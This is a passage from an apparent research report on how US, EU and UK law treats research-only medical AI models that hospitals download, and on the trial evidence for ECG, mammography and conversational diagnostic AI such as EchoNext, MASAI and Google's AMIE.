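- **Significant-risk studies.** The researchers also need an investigational device exemption (IDE) from the FDA. This category includes devices that are of substantial importance in diagnosing disease and could seriously harm a participant.

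A silent trial of QoQ-Med would probably be exempt, because the people giving care would not see its output. The exemption is less clear if emergency doctors do see it. If they still complete their usual ECG reading and blood tests, the researchers can argue that an established method confirms every diagnosis. But a doctor who sees "normal ECG" in the output might send a patient home without repeating the tests, leaving the result unconfirmed. A study that used the model to decide which patients' ECGs doctors read first would be hard to describe as low-risk, since a mistake could delay treatment for a heart attack.

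The researchers judge the risk first and the ethics board reviews their judgement, but the FDA makes the final decision. When the risk is unclear, researchers have good reason to ask the FDA before the study starts.

Labelling a model "research use only" does not settle its legal status. In US device law, the phrase comes from a rule on labelling in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. A company that sells a chemical to laboratories at an early stage of research can label it "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." An ECG or a chest X-ray is not a sample taken from the body, so the rule was not written for models that read them. Software that reads tissue slides comes closer, but even for laboratory products the FDA looks at how the company sells them, so the label would not help a company that taught hospitals to diagnose patients with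 its product.

### A US hospital downloads the weights

If a US hospital connects QoQ-Med to its image archive and ECG system and shows the output to emergency doctors, it intends the software to help diagnose patients. Because the software has that purpose and analyses medical images and signals, it is a medical device in this setting, even if its model card limits it to research.

The hospital is the most likely manufacturer, because it chose the medical purpose and built the working system. Doctors who make or alter software for their own practice fall under an exception. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who creates an ECG recorder for a smartphone. The doctor can give it to patients and share it with colleagues in a group practice without becoming a manufacturer, but would lose the exception by promoting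 it for general use by other doctors. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a hospital company with thousands of doctors in several states.

Federal law protects doctors' freedom to use legally marketed devices "off-label", for purposes the FDA has not authorised. That protection doesn't cover QoQ-Med, because nobody has authorised it for any medical use. Describing the project as research would make the investigational device rules apply instead.

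The note protects QoQ-Med's developers fairly well against the claim that they released an unauthorised device. That protection would weaken if they helped the hospital install the model for patient care, or advertised the hospital's results to attract others. The note would also protect them less if an injured patient sued. The patient never agreed to the licence or the disclaimer, so a court would have to consider what the developers knew and whether they owed the patient a duty.

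No court seems to have decided whether posting a model's weights for free counts as distributing a medical device, or how much a research-only disclaimer matters when thousands of people are likely to ignore it. It is also unclear how often the FDA would act against a hospital that built a tool for its own doctors.

### The European device rules

A model's status under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also depends on its purpose, but the regulation gives more weight to what the manufacturer says. It defines intended purpose as the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material or in the clinical evaluation.

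In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem under the law that preceded the MDR. The company BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, and a competitor argued that the system needed certification as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that a product for studying a process in the body is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so the ability to record a clinically useful signal was not enough.

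That ruling helps a developer who releases a model for research, if the rest of the material is consistent with the disclaimer. QoQ-Med's model card is reasonably consistent. MARCUS's reference to clinical decision support would be harder to reconcile with a research-only disclaimer. The MDR also applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free product can meet that test, but it is debatable whether model weights that a university posts for other researchers do.

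If someone gives the model a diagnostic purpose, the MDR puts it in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The class rises to IIb if the software's mistakes could lead to serious harm, and to III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. A model that helps decide whether a patient is having a heart attack could easily belong in class III. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent certification organisation, has to assess the device before the manufacturer can sell it.

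A study on patients to assess such a device is a clinical investigation. If the aim is certification, the sponsor has to apply to the national authority and obtain an ethics review. A university study with no plan for certification has to meet fewer EU requirements, plus national rules that vary by country. A research-only note on the model does not remove the duties of the people running the study in either case.

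### The AI Act's exemptions and dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has three exemptions that look helpful to a research release. They appear in Article 2 of the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Each has a limit:

| Exemption | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Models developed and used solely for scientific research | Use in ordinary patient care is not solely research |
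| Research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service | Testing in real-world conditions is not covered |
| Systems released under free and open-source licences | The exemption ends if someone markets the system or puts it into service as high-risk |

QoQ-Med's developers can probably rely on the research exemption for their own release, but a hospital that shows the model's output to doctors can't, because it is using the model to treat patients.

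A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it, according to a joint FAQ by the EU's AI Board and the MDCG (2025), a group of national device regulators. Most diagnostic software meets both conditions. Its makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check their training data for bias, allow human oversight and build in automatic event logs. The logs would provide some of the records an investigator needs after a patient is harmed.

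These duties start later than the EU first planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, sets the date for AI in medical devices and similar products at August 2, 2028. The previous date was August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A system lawfully on the market by the new date doesn't have to meet the duties unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

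The same amendment moved machinery into a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's requirements apply directly. It did not move medical devices, which disappointed the industry group MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Instead, the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to identify duties that it can limit because device law already gives equal protection.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), published on December 16, would revise the MDR and the AI Act's list of product laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that this would move medical devices to the same part of the list as machinery. A hospital planning for 2028 therefore can't be certain which AI Act duties will apply to a product it buys.

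### A European hospital downloads the weights

If a hospital in the EU connects QoQ-Med to its systems and uses it in routine care, the hospital is probably making a device for its own use. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts such hospitals from most of the regulation's requirements under certain conditions. The main condition, according to Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR*, is that no equivalent certified device can meet the needs of the hospital's patients.

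The hospital still has to meet the MDR's basic requirements for safety and performance. It needs a quality management system, documents that describe the device and justify its use, a public declaration, and a process for learning from problems. It can't transfer the device to a separate legal entity, so it couldn't give its system to a hospital run by another organisation. The rule also excludes industrial-scale production.

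QoQ-Med would have trouble meeting these conditions. Certified software already exists for reading ECGs and chest X-rays. The hospital could argue that no certified product combines both with the written record, but it would have to explain why its patients need the combination. It would also need evidence that the model performs well enough, but the published results include several datasets on which the model apparently gave every patient the same answer.

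If the hospital qualifies, the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply. The MDCG's FAQ lists in-house devices as not high-risk because no notified body assesses them. reuschlaw's *Interplay between MDR/IVDR and AIA in AI-assisted medical devices (MDAI)* adds that these devices still have to meet certain requirements. A company that sold the same software to the hospital would need an outside assessment and, from August 2028, would have to meet the high-risk duties. The hospital would have to do neither, although its engineers may have less experience of making medical software. The FAQ isn't legally binding, so a court could disagree.

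Under the AI Act, a company that turns QoQ-Med into a commercial product becomes the provider, with the main legal responsibility. The original provider normally has to cooperate by sharing technical documents, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk.

UniReason-Med's ban on patient care seems clear enough to qualify for the exception. QoQ-Med's note is more doubtful, since it says only that the model is unsuitable before extensive testing, which implies that clinical use might be acceptable later. Developers therefore benefit from writing a stronger disclaimer, even though a company building on their model may badly need to know about its failures. If the research exemption covers the original release, the developers may never have been providers under the AI Act, in which case they would have no duty to cooperate.

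A new EU product liability law applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. The law excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion would often cover a university that posts model weights for research, but not a company that builds them into a product.

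Websites that host models may have duties too. MDR Regulator's *Digital platforms and AI-driven medical software* describes 2025 guidance on the responsibilities of platforms that offer medical device software. The guidance would matter to a model-sharing site if one of its models counted as a device, which depends largely on what the developer writes about the model.

### The United Kingdom and the AI Airlock

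Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR. Both laws define a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends. The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so medical AI falls mainly under device law and the health service's standards.

If a hospital trust in England downloads QoQ-Med, adapts it and shows the output to its own doctors, the trust takes on the manufacturer's role. But the 2002 regulations mostly cover products supplied to others. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has generally treated devices that a hospital makes and uses within one legal entity as outside the regulations. If the trust supplied its system to another trust, it would have to comply with the regulations in full.

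The trust would still have to follow the two National Health Service safety standards described at the start of this report. One applies to whoever makes health software and the other to the organisation that uses it, so the trust would have to do the work of both. QoQ-Med's disclaimer would give the trust no evidence for its safety case and would make it hard to claim that the developers had vouched for the model.

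A manufacturer that wants to test an uncertified device on patients in order to sell it must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before the study begins. A trust that studies its own device on its own patients, with no plan to supply it, generally does not have to. The rules are therefore unclear for a trust that starts with a local project and later finds a commercial partner. The government said in 2022 that it planned stricter rules for medical software and devices made in hospitals.

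The MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to study how device rules should apply to new kinds of AI. It works with a small number of products in simulated or real settings to find problems that existing rules handle badly. The first group included Philips software that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report, which raises some of the same questions about invented findings as QoQ-Med. Taking part doesn't count as approval, so the Airlock can't make a downloaded model legal for patient care. But it could help the MHRA decide what evidence to request from a developer who wants to turn such a model into a product.

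### Open release or tighter gates

The best argument for open release is that outsiders find problems the developers missed or left out. Because they had the weights, Xu and colleagues could test QoQ-Med on eight ECG diagnoses, where it did barely better than guessing. A developer who approved each user could refuse access to likely critics or take months to reply. Hospitals in poorer countries might also struggle to meet conditions written for large universities.

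Restricting access to QoQ-Med alone may achieve little if other models remain open. Netra-Med's developer trained it using 50,000 examples and a single graphics card with 22 gigabytes of memory. Its average score across six medical benchmarks was 63.5%, compared with a published 63.7% for GPT-4o, although the two scores came from different test set-ups. If one person can make a model like this from an open one, a determined hospital could too.

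The main argument for stricter access controls is that a developer can't recall model weights once they have been downloaded. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a medical device can contact its customers, send a correction or withdraw the product. Dai and colleagues could correct their model card, but they have no list of the people who downloaded the model and no control over versions that others have made. Even a registration form would let a developer email users about a fault such as a reversed description of bleeding on brain scans.

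A gate also shows people the warning before they download the model and gives the developer better evidence of a research purpose. It does both even if users are dishonest, but keeping the model out of clinics depends on their honesty. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-CXR, has stronger checks, requiring researchers to identify themselves, complete training and sign an agreement. Such checks are easier to justify for patient data, because access alone can harm someone's privacy, than for model weights, which cause harm only if someone misuses them.

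How strict access controls should be depends on how often doctors use research models on patients, which nobody seems to have measured. If such use is rare, open weights with a clear warning are probably better, because outside testing is useful and the risk is small. If it is common, registration would be worth the inconvenience, but hospitals would also need their own controls. A hospital's IT department can decide which software receives patient data, which would catch models copied from another site as well as those downloaded from the developer's page.

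## Trials of single-purpose image and ECG software

The best evidence for medical AI is for software that answers one fixed question, such as how suspicious a mammogram looks or whether an ECG shows signs of a weak heart. Researchers have tested several of these products in randomised trials with thousands of patients. There appears to be no comparable trial of QoQ-Med or MARCUS. Such a trial would be much harder to design because these models can answer almost any question about an image or signal.

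### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the exams that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each exam a risk score. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also use the software's output to help find cancers.

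*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are cancers that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the exam. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

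| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, which they defined as a rate no more than 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard.

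Sensitivity was higher without an increase in false alarms, which affected about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading. The reduction would have been 50% if every exam had needed one reading instead of two, so about one exam in nine must still have had two.

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because sensitivity can rise when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers do not fall. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. In the whole trial, radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 64 or so were probably slow-growing cancers that double reading would have caught at the next screening. Some may never have caused harm, and finding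 those leads to needless treatment. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The MASAI result also comes from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7, in one screening programme. On stored Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it was no better at flagging interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in Britain. The software had done well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but the live images differed enough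 that the team had to reset the software's cut-off for calling an exam suspicious.

### EchoNext, from stored ECGs to clearance

EchoNext uses an ECG to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, meaning a problem with the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Doctors normally need an ultrasound to diagnose this. A cardiology team at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University trained the model on pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds from 230,000 patients. The model's inputs are the ECG itself, the patient's age and sex, and five standard ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration.

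After testing EchoNext on stored data from four hospital systems, the team compared it with 13 cardiologists. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that the model identified 77% of structural heart problems, compared with 64% for cardiologists working alone and 69% for cardiologists who could see its output. The cardiologists must therefore have overruled the model in some cases where it was right. The comparison slightly favors EchoNext because cardiologists don't usually try to diagnose these diseases from an ECG.

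The team then ran EchoNext in an eight-month silent trial, without the doctors' knowledge, on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound. It labelled 9% of them high-risk. Over the next year, 55% of these high-risk patients had an ultrasound for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for a first ultrasound. The hospital estimates that scanning the other high-risk patients could have found about 2,000 more cases. This estimate is probably too high, because doctors tend to order ultrasounds for the patients who seem most ill.

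On June 8, 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared EchoNext for sale. The evidence came from 102,219 patients in the United States and Canada who had an ECG and an ultrasound within 30 days of each other. The published summary describes the data as "retrospective" in one place and "prospectively enrolled" in another. Retrospective seems more likely, since the tests were ones that doctors had ordered for ordinary care. EchoNext answers yes or no to seven questions:

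| Condition | Share of patients with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% |
| Weak left ventricle | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
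| High pressure in the lung arteries | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% |
| Severely thickened left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

EchoNext misses about a quarter of patients with structural heart disease and more than half of those with a severely thickened left ventricle. This is why the FDA's terms prohibit using a negative result to rule out further tests. The patients had a high rate of disease because a doctor had already thought each needed an ultrasound. If only 5% of patients had a leaking valve, the positive predictive value for that condition would fall from 42% to an estimated 16%, according to the summary.

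The cleared version also seems to raise far more alarms than EchoNext did in the silent trial. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table, it would flag at least a quarter of any group of patients, compared with 9% in the trial. Healthier patients may trigger fewer false alarms, but the trial probably also used a stricter cut-off. If so, a hospital that buys EchoNext shouldn't expect three-quarters of its alarms to be correct.

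Outside researchers have been able to test EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran it unchanged on 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital. Its AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.79, slightly below the 0.82 on its developers' own test set. But its probabilities for individual diseases were badly wrong. It gave patients an average 40% chance of having a narrowed aortic valve, when 5% had one. The same thing happened on the developers' data, so the new hospital was not the cause. Otabor and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adjusting for how common each disease had been in the training data.

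Nobody has yet shown that patients live longer or better because of EchoNext. A randomised trial called SAGE is testing it in emergency departments. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* describes one participant, a 45-year-old man whom doctors had treated for asthma and sent home. EchoNext flagged his ECG, an ultrasound showed advanced heart muscle disease, and he had a heart transplant six months later. The case shows how the software could help, but not how often it does, or how many people have an unnecessary ultrasound for each person it helps. The hospital has a financial interest in EchoNext because it has invested in the company the lead developer founded to sell it.

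### What ECG alerts changed

Randomised trials of other ECG software have also measured what happened after an alert, because an alert can help a patient only if a doctor reads it and does something different.

The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes the clearest example, a 2024 trial in Taiwan with 43,234 patients. Software alerted doctors when an ECG suggested the kind of heart attack that raises the ST segment. Doctors treat these heart attacks by threading a balloon into the blocked artery, and heart muscle dies while the patient waits. In emergency departments, the median time from arrival to balloon was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without them. That comparison covers only the patients who had the procedure, a small share of the total. The 14-minute gain is still worthwhile, and the doctors already knew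 what to do when the alert was right.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested software that used ECGs to estimate hospital patients' risk of dying and sent doctors a report and a warning about those at high risk. The trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group.

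This is the strongest kind of result, because death is the outcome that matters most and needs no interpretation. But the effect was barely statistically significant, and one of the secondary results looks implausibly large. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. Few heart treatments cut deaths by more than 90%, so a message that only prompts doctors to look again is unlikely to do so. The review also notes that several researchers declared a financial interest in the software. A second trial in another country would be valuable.

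In 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reported a trial of 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital, none of whom were under the care of a cardiologist. Doctors in the alert group received the software's estimate of whether the left ventricle was pumping weakly. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a weak left ventricle in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group, a difference of roughly 28 people. About 17% of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound, so the alerts seem to have changed which patients got one rather than how many. An earlier diagnosis is useful because good drugs exist for this condition, but the number of diagnoses doesn't show whether these patients took the drugs or benefited from them.

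Results from randomised ECG-alert trials in 2026 appear scarce. *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* describes the nearest trial, ALERT. Doctors at 35 US hospitals received alerts, based on heart ultrasound reports, that a patient had serious valve disease, with advice on what to do next. The first part of the trial's main measure is the time until the patient had a valve repaired or replaced, which is closer to a benefit than a new diagnosis is. A trial in Montreal is also testing EchoNext, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Identification*.

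### How narrow a cleared use can be

In August 2026 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which checks ECGs for signs of pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Hodson (2026) lists the limits on its use:

- The patient must be at least 40 and have breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling.
- The patient must have no known history of pulmonary hypertension.
- The ECG must be a resting twelve-lead recording from a healthcare facility, without a pacemaker rhythm.
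- The answer is only yes or no, and doctors must interpret it alongside other information.
- Doctors should not use it to monitor a patient over time.

The 61-year-old smoker with chest pain from the start of this report would qualify. But the software would not help the emergency doctor judge whether the patient was having a heart attack, which is the urgent question. A breathless 38-year-old would not qualify, nor would the 61-year-old if a doctor wanted a second reading a month later to check whether treatment was working.

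Two cleared products that appear to detect the same condition may use different definitions of it. Tempus ECG-PH looks for a mean pressure above 20 mmHg in the pulmonary artery, which doctors normally confirm by passing a tube into the heart. EchoNext's corresponding output uses a cut-off of 45 mmHg for the peak pressure, as estimated by ultrasound. A patient could therefore test positive on one and negative on the other, and both results could be correct. Definitions this specific show exactly what the evidence for each product covers.

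### The 1,357-device review

Most cleared products have not been tested in a trial like MASAI. Of the 1,357 authorised AI devices in the review described earlier, only 34 were linked to a registered trial. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 of those trials, and a patient outcome in three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three trials for the 1,059 radiology devices, compared with 12 for the 126 heart devices.

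The count of 34 trials by Abulibdeh and colleagues appears to omit MASAI, even though they cite one of its early reports. MASAI is in the registry they used, and the software it tested, Transpara, has FDA clearance, according to the study of Transpara's different versions. But their table lists no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States, as MASAI did. If their search missed the best-known trial in the field, it probably missed others. The count also errs in the other direction, by including four supposedly prospective trials that the table classes as retrospective. Even so, the true number of devices with a trial would have to be many times higher than 34 to change the overall picture.

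Some of these devices, such as software that outlines an organ on a scan for a radiologist to correct, carry little risk and don't need a trial that counts deaths. But not all of them are low-risk. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 and found that the FDA had put every one in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Only six reported a randomised trial.

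Another reply is that a new trial would repeat old work, because most devices resemble one already on sale, which is the usual basis for FDA clearance. This is persuasive when the earlier device has good evidence and the new one does the same job, but the resemblance can be loose. The FDA cleared EchoNext because of its similarity to Viz HCM, which detects a single disease of the heart muscle. EchoNext did have data on 102,219 patients, whereas 22.8% of AI devices for orthopaedic surgery reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier product, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*.

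Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare AI with other medical devices, which may have equally thin evidence. As part of a remedy, they propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance, but a single minimum doesn't suit every product. A breast screening trial of that size would probably have three or four interval cancers in total, far too few to compare two groups. A trial of the heart attack alerts, by contrast, could show a benefit by measuring the minutes saved.

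### From one question to any question

Some of this proof carries over to multimodal clinical models, but they lack several features that made these trials possible.

When software answers a fixed question, researchers can count how often it is right. EchoNext has seven outputs, and its developers set sensitivity and specificity targets for each before the test. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need roughly 250 patients who have the disease. If it affects 1 in 100 patients, they need 25,000 patients in all, and if it affects 1 in 1,000, they need 250,000. EchoNext's developers could find enough patients for a handful of common conditions, but this would be harder for QoQ-Med, which could name hundreds of diseases, many of them rare, from any mixture of scans, ECGs and notes.

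Free text is also harder to score. An ultrasound shows whether EchoNext's "yes" was right. But if a model writes that an ECG shows "subtle changes that could reflect early ischaemia" (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), it is unclear whether to count that as a heart attack found or missed. Two graders might disagree, and the model might phrase its answer differently if the doctor reworded the question. A model that answers only in words also has no score threshold to adjust. Google's team could move the threshold when its software was used on unfamiliar mammograms in Britain.

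The doctor's role also varies more with open-ended models. In MASAI, the score decided how many radiologists read each exam, whereas one doctor might ask an open-ended model for a full diagnosis and another might ask only whether the QT interval is long. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that met the review's criteria. In that trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it, although the model alone scored 92%. As with EchoNext and the cardiologists, the model's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how well doctors did with it.

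Updates to open-ended models are also harder to test than updates to single-purpose software. EchoNext is locked, so its answers don't change between the test and the clinic. When Transpara's makers released a new version, researchers could run both versions on the same mammograms and compare the scores. A new version of an open-ended model may improve on X-rays, get worse on ECGs and write more confidently about both, so a comparison would have to cover every use that matters.

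A trial can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring only patient outcomes. Researchers could randomly give emergency doctors access to a model and count missed heart attacks, without grading its answers. This is a strong argument for outcome trials of open-ended systems, but the result would apply only to the questions those doctors asked. A benefit for common conditions could also hide harm to the few patients with a torn aorta.

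Developers could instead restrict the model to one question at a time and test each use before allowing it. That would make the MASAI approach workable, but it would remove most of the flexibility that makes these models attractive. A compromise is to let a general system pass some questions to single-purpose software. Doctors can already submit an ECG to EchoNext through OpenEvidence, an AI platform that supports clinical decisions. The evidence behind EchoNext's clearance would cover its yes-or-no result, but not any explanation a language model added.

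## AMIE: from simulated patients to a clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. It is one of the few open-ended diagnostic systems that researchers have tried on real patients. In 2025 Google tested a version that could ask for skin photographs, ECGs and medical documents, but only with actors playing patients. The version that later interviewed patients at a Boston clinic used text alone, so AMIE's ability to read images and ECGs remains untested in live care.

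### How AMIE decides what to ask for

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg et al., 2025) describes the version of AMIE that accepts images. It combines Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general Google model, with software that divides the consultation into three phases: history, diagnosis and treatment plan, and the patient's remaining questions. During the first phase, the software keeps a hidden list of possible diagnoses and a profile of the patient, which includes a ranked list of missing information. It regularly prompts Gemini to assess whether there is enough information to move on. If there isn't, Gemini writes a question about one of the missing items.

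That question can be a request for an image. If a patient mentions a rash, AMIE asks for a photograph, and may ask for another in better light. If the symptoms suggest a heart problem, it may ask for an ECG. Gemini then has to describe the image in detail, including the heart rate, the rhythm, and the main waves and intervals if it is an ECG. The software updates the profile and the list of diagnoses. After asking more questions to test the leading diagnoses, AMIE gives the patient a ranked list of five to ten conditions and cites findings from the image as reasons.

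For the 61-year-old with chest pain, AMIE might list both a heart attack and acid reflux as possible diagnoses, request an ECG, and rank the heart attack first after describing a raised ST segment. If that description is wrong, AMIE may base its later questions and diagnosis on the error.

Saab and colleagues tested the added software in computer-simulated consultations. The table shows how often the first diagnosis on the list was right.

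| Type of case | Gemini alone | Gemini with AMIE's software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 89% | 98% |
| Skin photographs (PAD-UFES-20) | 75% | 84% |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 20% | 28% |

The software helped with all three, but AMIE's first diagnosis was still wrong in 72% of the ECG cases. The test conditions were also favourable, because Gemini simulated the patient, graded the results and, for the ECG cases, had written a medical history to fit the known diagnosis.

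In another test, adding a conversation to the image raised accuracy on every dataset. Neither comparison included a condition with the conversation but no image, which is the test that exposed mirages in other models.

### The study with actors

For the main study, Saab and colleagues used a format common in medical schools, in which trained actors play patients. In each of 105 scenarios, the same actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Nineteen doctors from India and Canada shared the 105 chats assigned to doctors. The paper reports 25 actors in its abstract but 20 in its methods section. Eighteen specialists in skin disease, heart disease and internal medicine served as raters, and three of them rated each consultation without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had conducted it.

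The ECGs came from PTB-XL, a public collection that QoQ-Med's developers also used. Saab and colleagues chose recordings whose diagnoses were ambiguous, so that a doctor would also need the patient's history. PTB-XL gives little more than each patient's age and sex, so the team invented the symptoms and medical history. Cardiologists checked that the diagnosis required both the invented details and the ECG. For half of the ECG and document cases, the actor uploaded a smartphone photograph of a screen instead of a clean image.

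Overall, AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. The advantage was statistically significant for clinical documents but not for ECGs or skin photographs, perhaps because splitting the cases by type left fewer in each group. Specialists rated AMIE's interpretation of all three types more highly than the doctors'. They preferred AMIE on 7 of 9 measures of how it handled images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other measures, such as history-taking and the treatment plan. The actors also found AMIE more polite and empathetic.

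The specialists recorded cases where AMIE or a doctor reported a finding that was not in the image, and found no significant difference between the two in how often this happened. These errors lowered the doctors' diagnostic accuracy more than AMIE's, and so did poor image quality. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE copes better with poor images and recovers better from its own misreadings. But the same pattern would appear if AMIE relied more on the conversation and less on the image, because a misread ECG would then affect its diagnosis less.

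AMIE's developers argue that its advantage came partly from the images, because its diagnoses were more accurate when specialists judged that it had used the image in its reasoning. This evidence is indirect, since the specialists could judge only what AMIE wrote, and the cases where it cited the image well may have been easier. A better test would be to repeat some of the consultations with another patient's ECG and see whether the diagnoses change.

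The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they normally talk to patients and examine them. Typing questions into a chat window was unfamiliar to them, but AMIE's developers had designed it to work that way.

### What acted cases leave out

Each scenario came with a relevant image, ready for the actor to upload, but a patient at home with chest pain rarely has a twelve-lead ECG. Saab and colleagues point out that people can record ECGs with consumer devices. However, a smartwatch usually records only one lead, which can show an irregular rhythm but is a poor way to look for a heart attack. A real patient might also send last year's ECG, a relative's ECG, or a file that fails to load.

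The invented histories are another weakness, because a writer who knows the diagnosis tends to include the symptoms that point to it. A real patient may have two illnesses, forget a medicine or describe pain misleadingly. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that the histories may not match what happened to the people whose ECGs they used. An actor also can't get worse during the chat, and nobody comes to harm if AMIE advises them to wait.

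Later work has mostly used simulations. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a test of AMIE over several visits per patient, again with actors. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes live video consultations in simulated settings.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* comes closer to testing AMIE with real ECGs. General cardiologists assessed real patients' stored records, including ECGs and heart scans. Random assignment determined whether they had AMIE's help. Subspecialists then rated the assessments without knowing which cardiologists had used AMIE. The study tests whether AMIE helps cardiologists assess prepared case files, but not whether it helps while a patient is waiting.

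### Real patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study of AMIE with real patients. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what next steps to discuss with their doctor. The clinic's doctors received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

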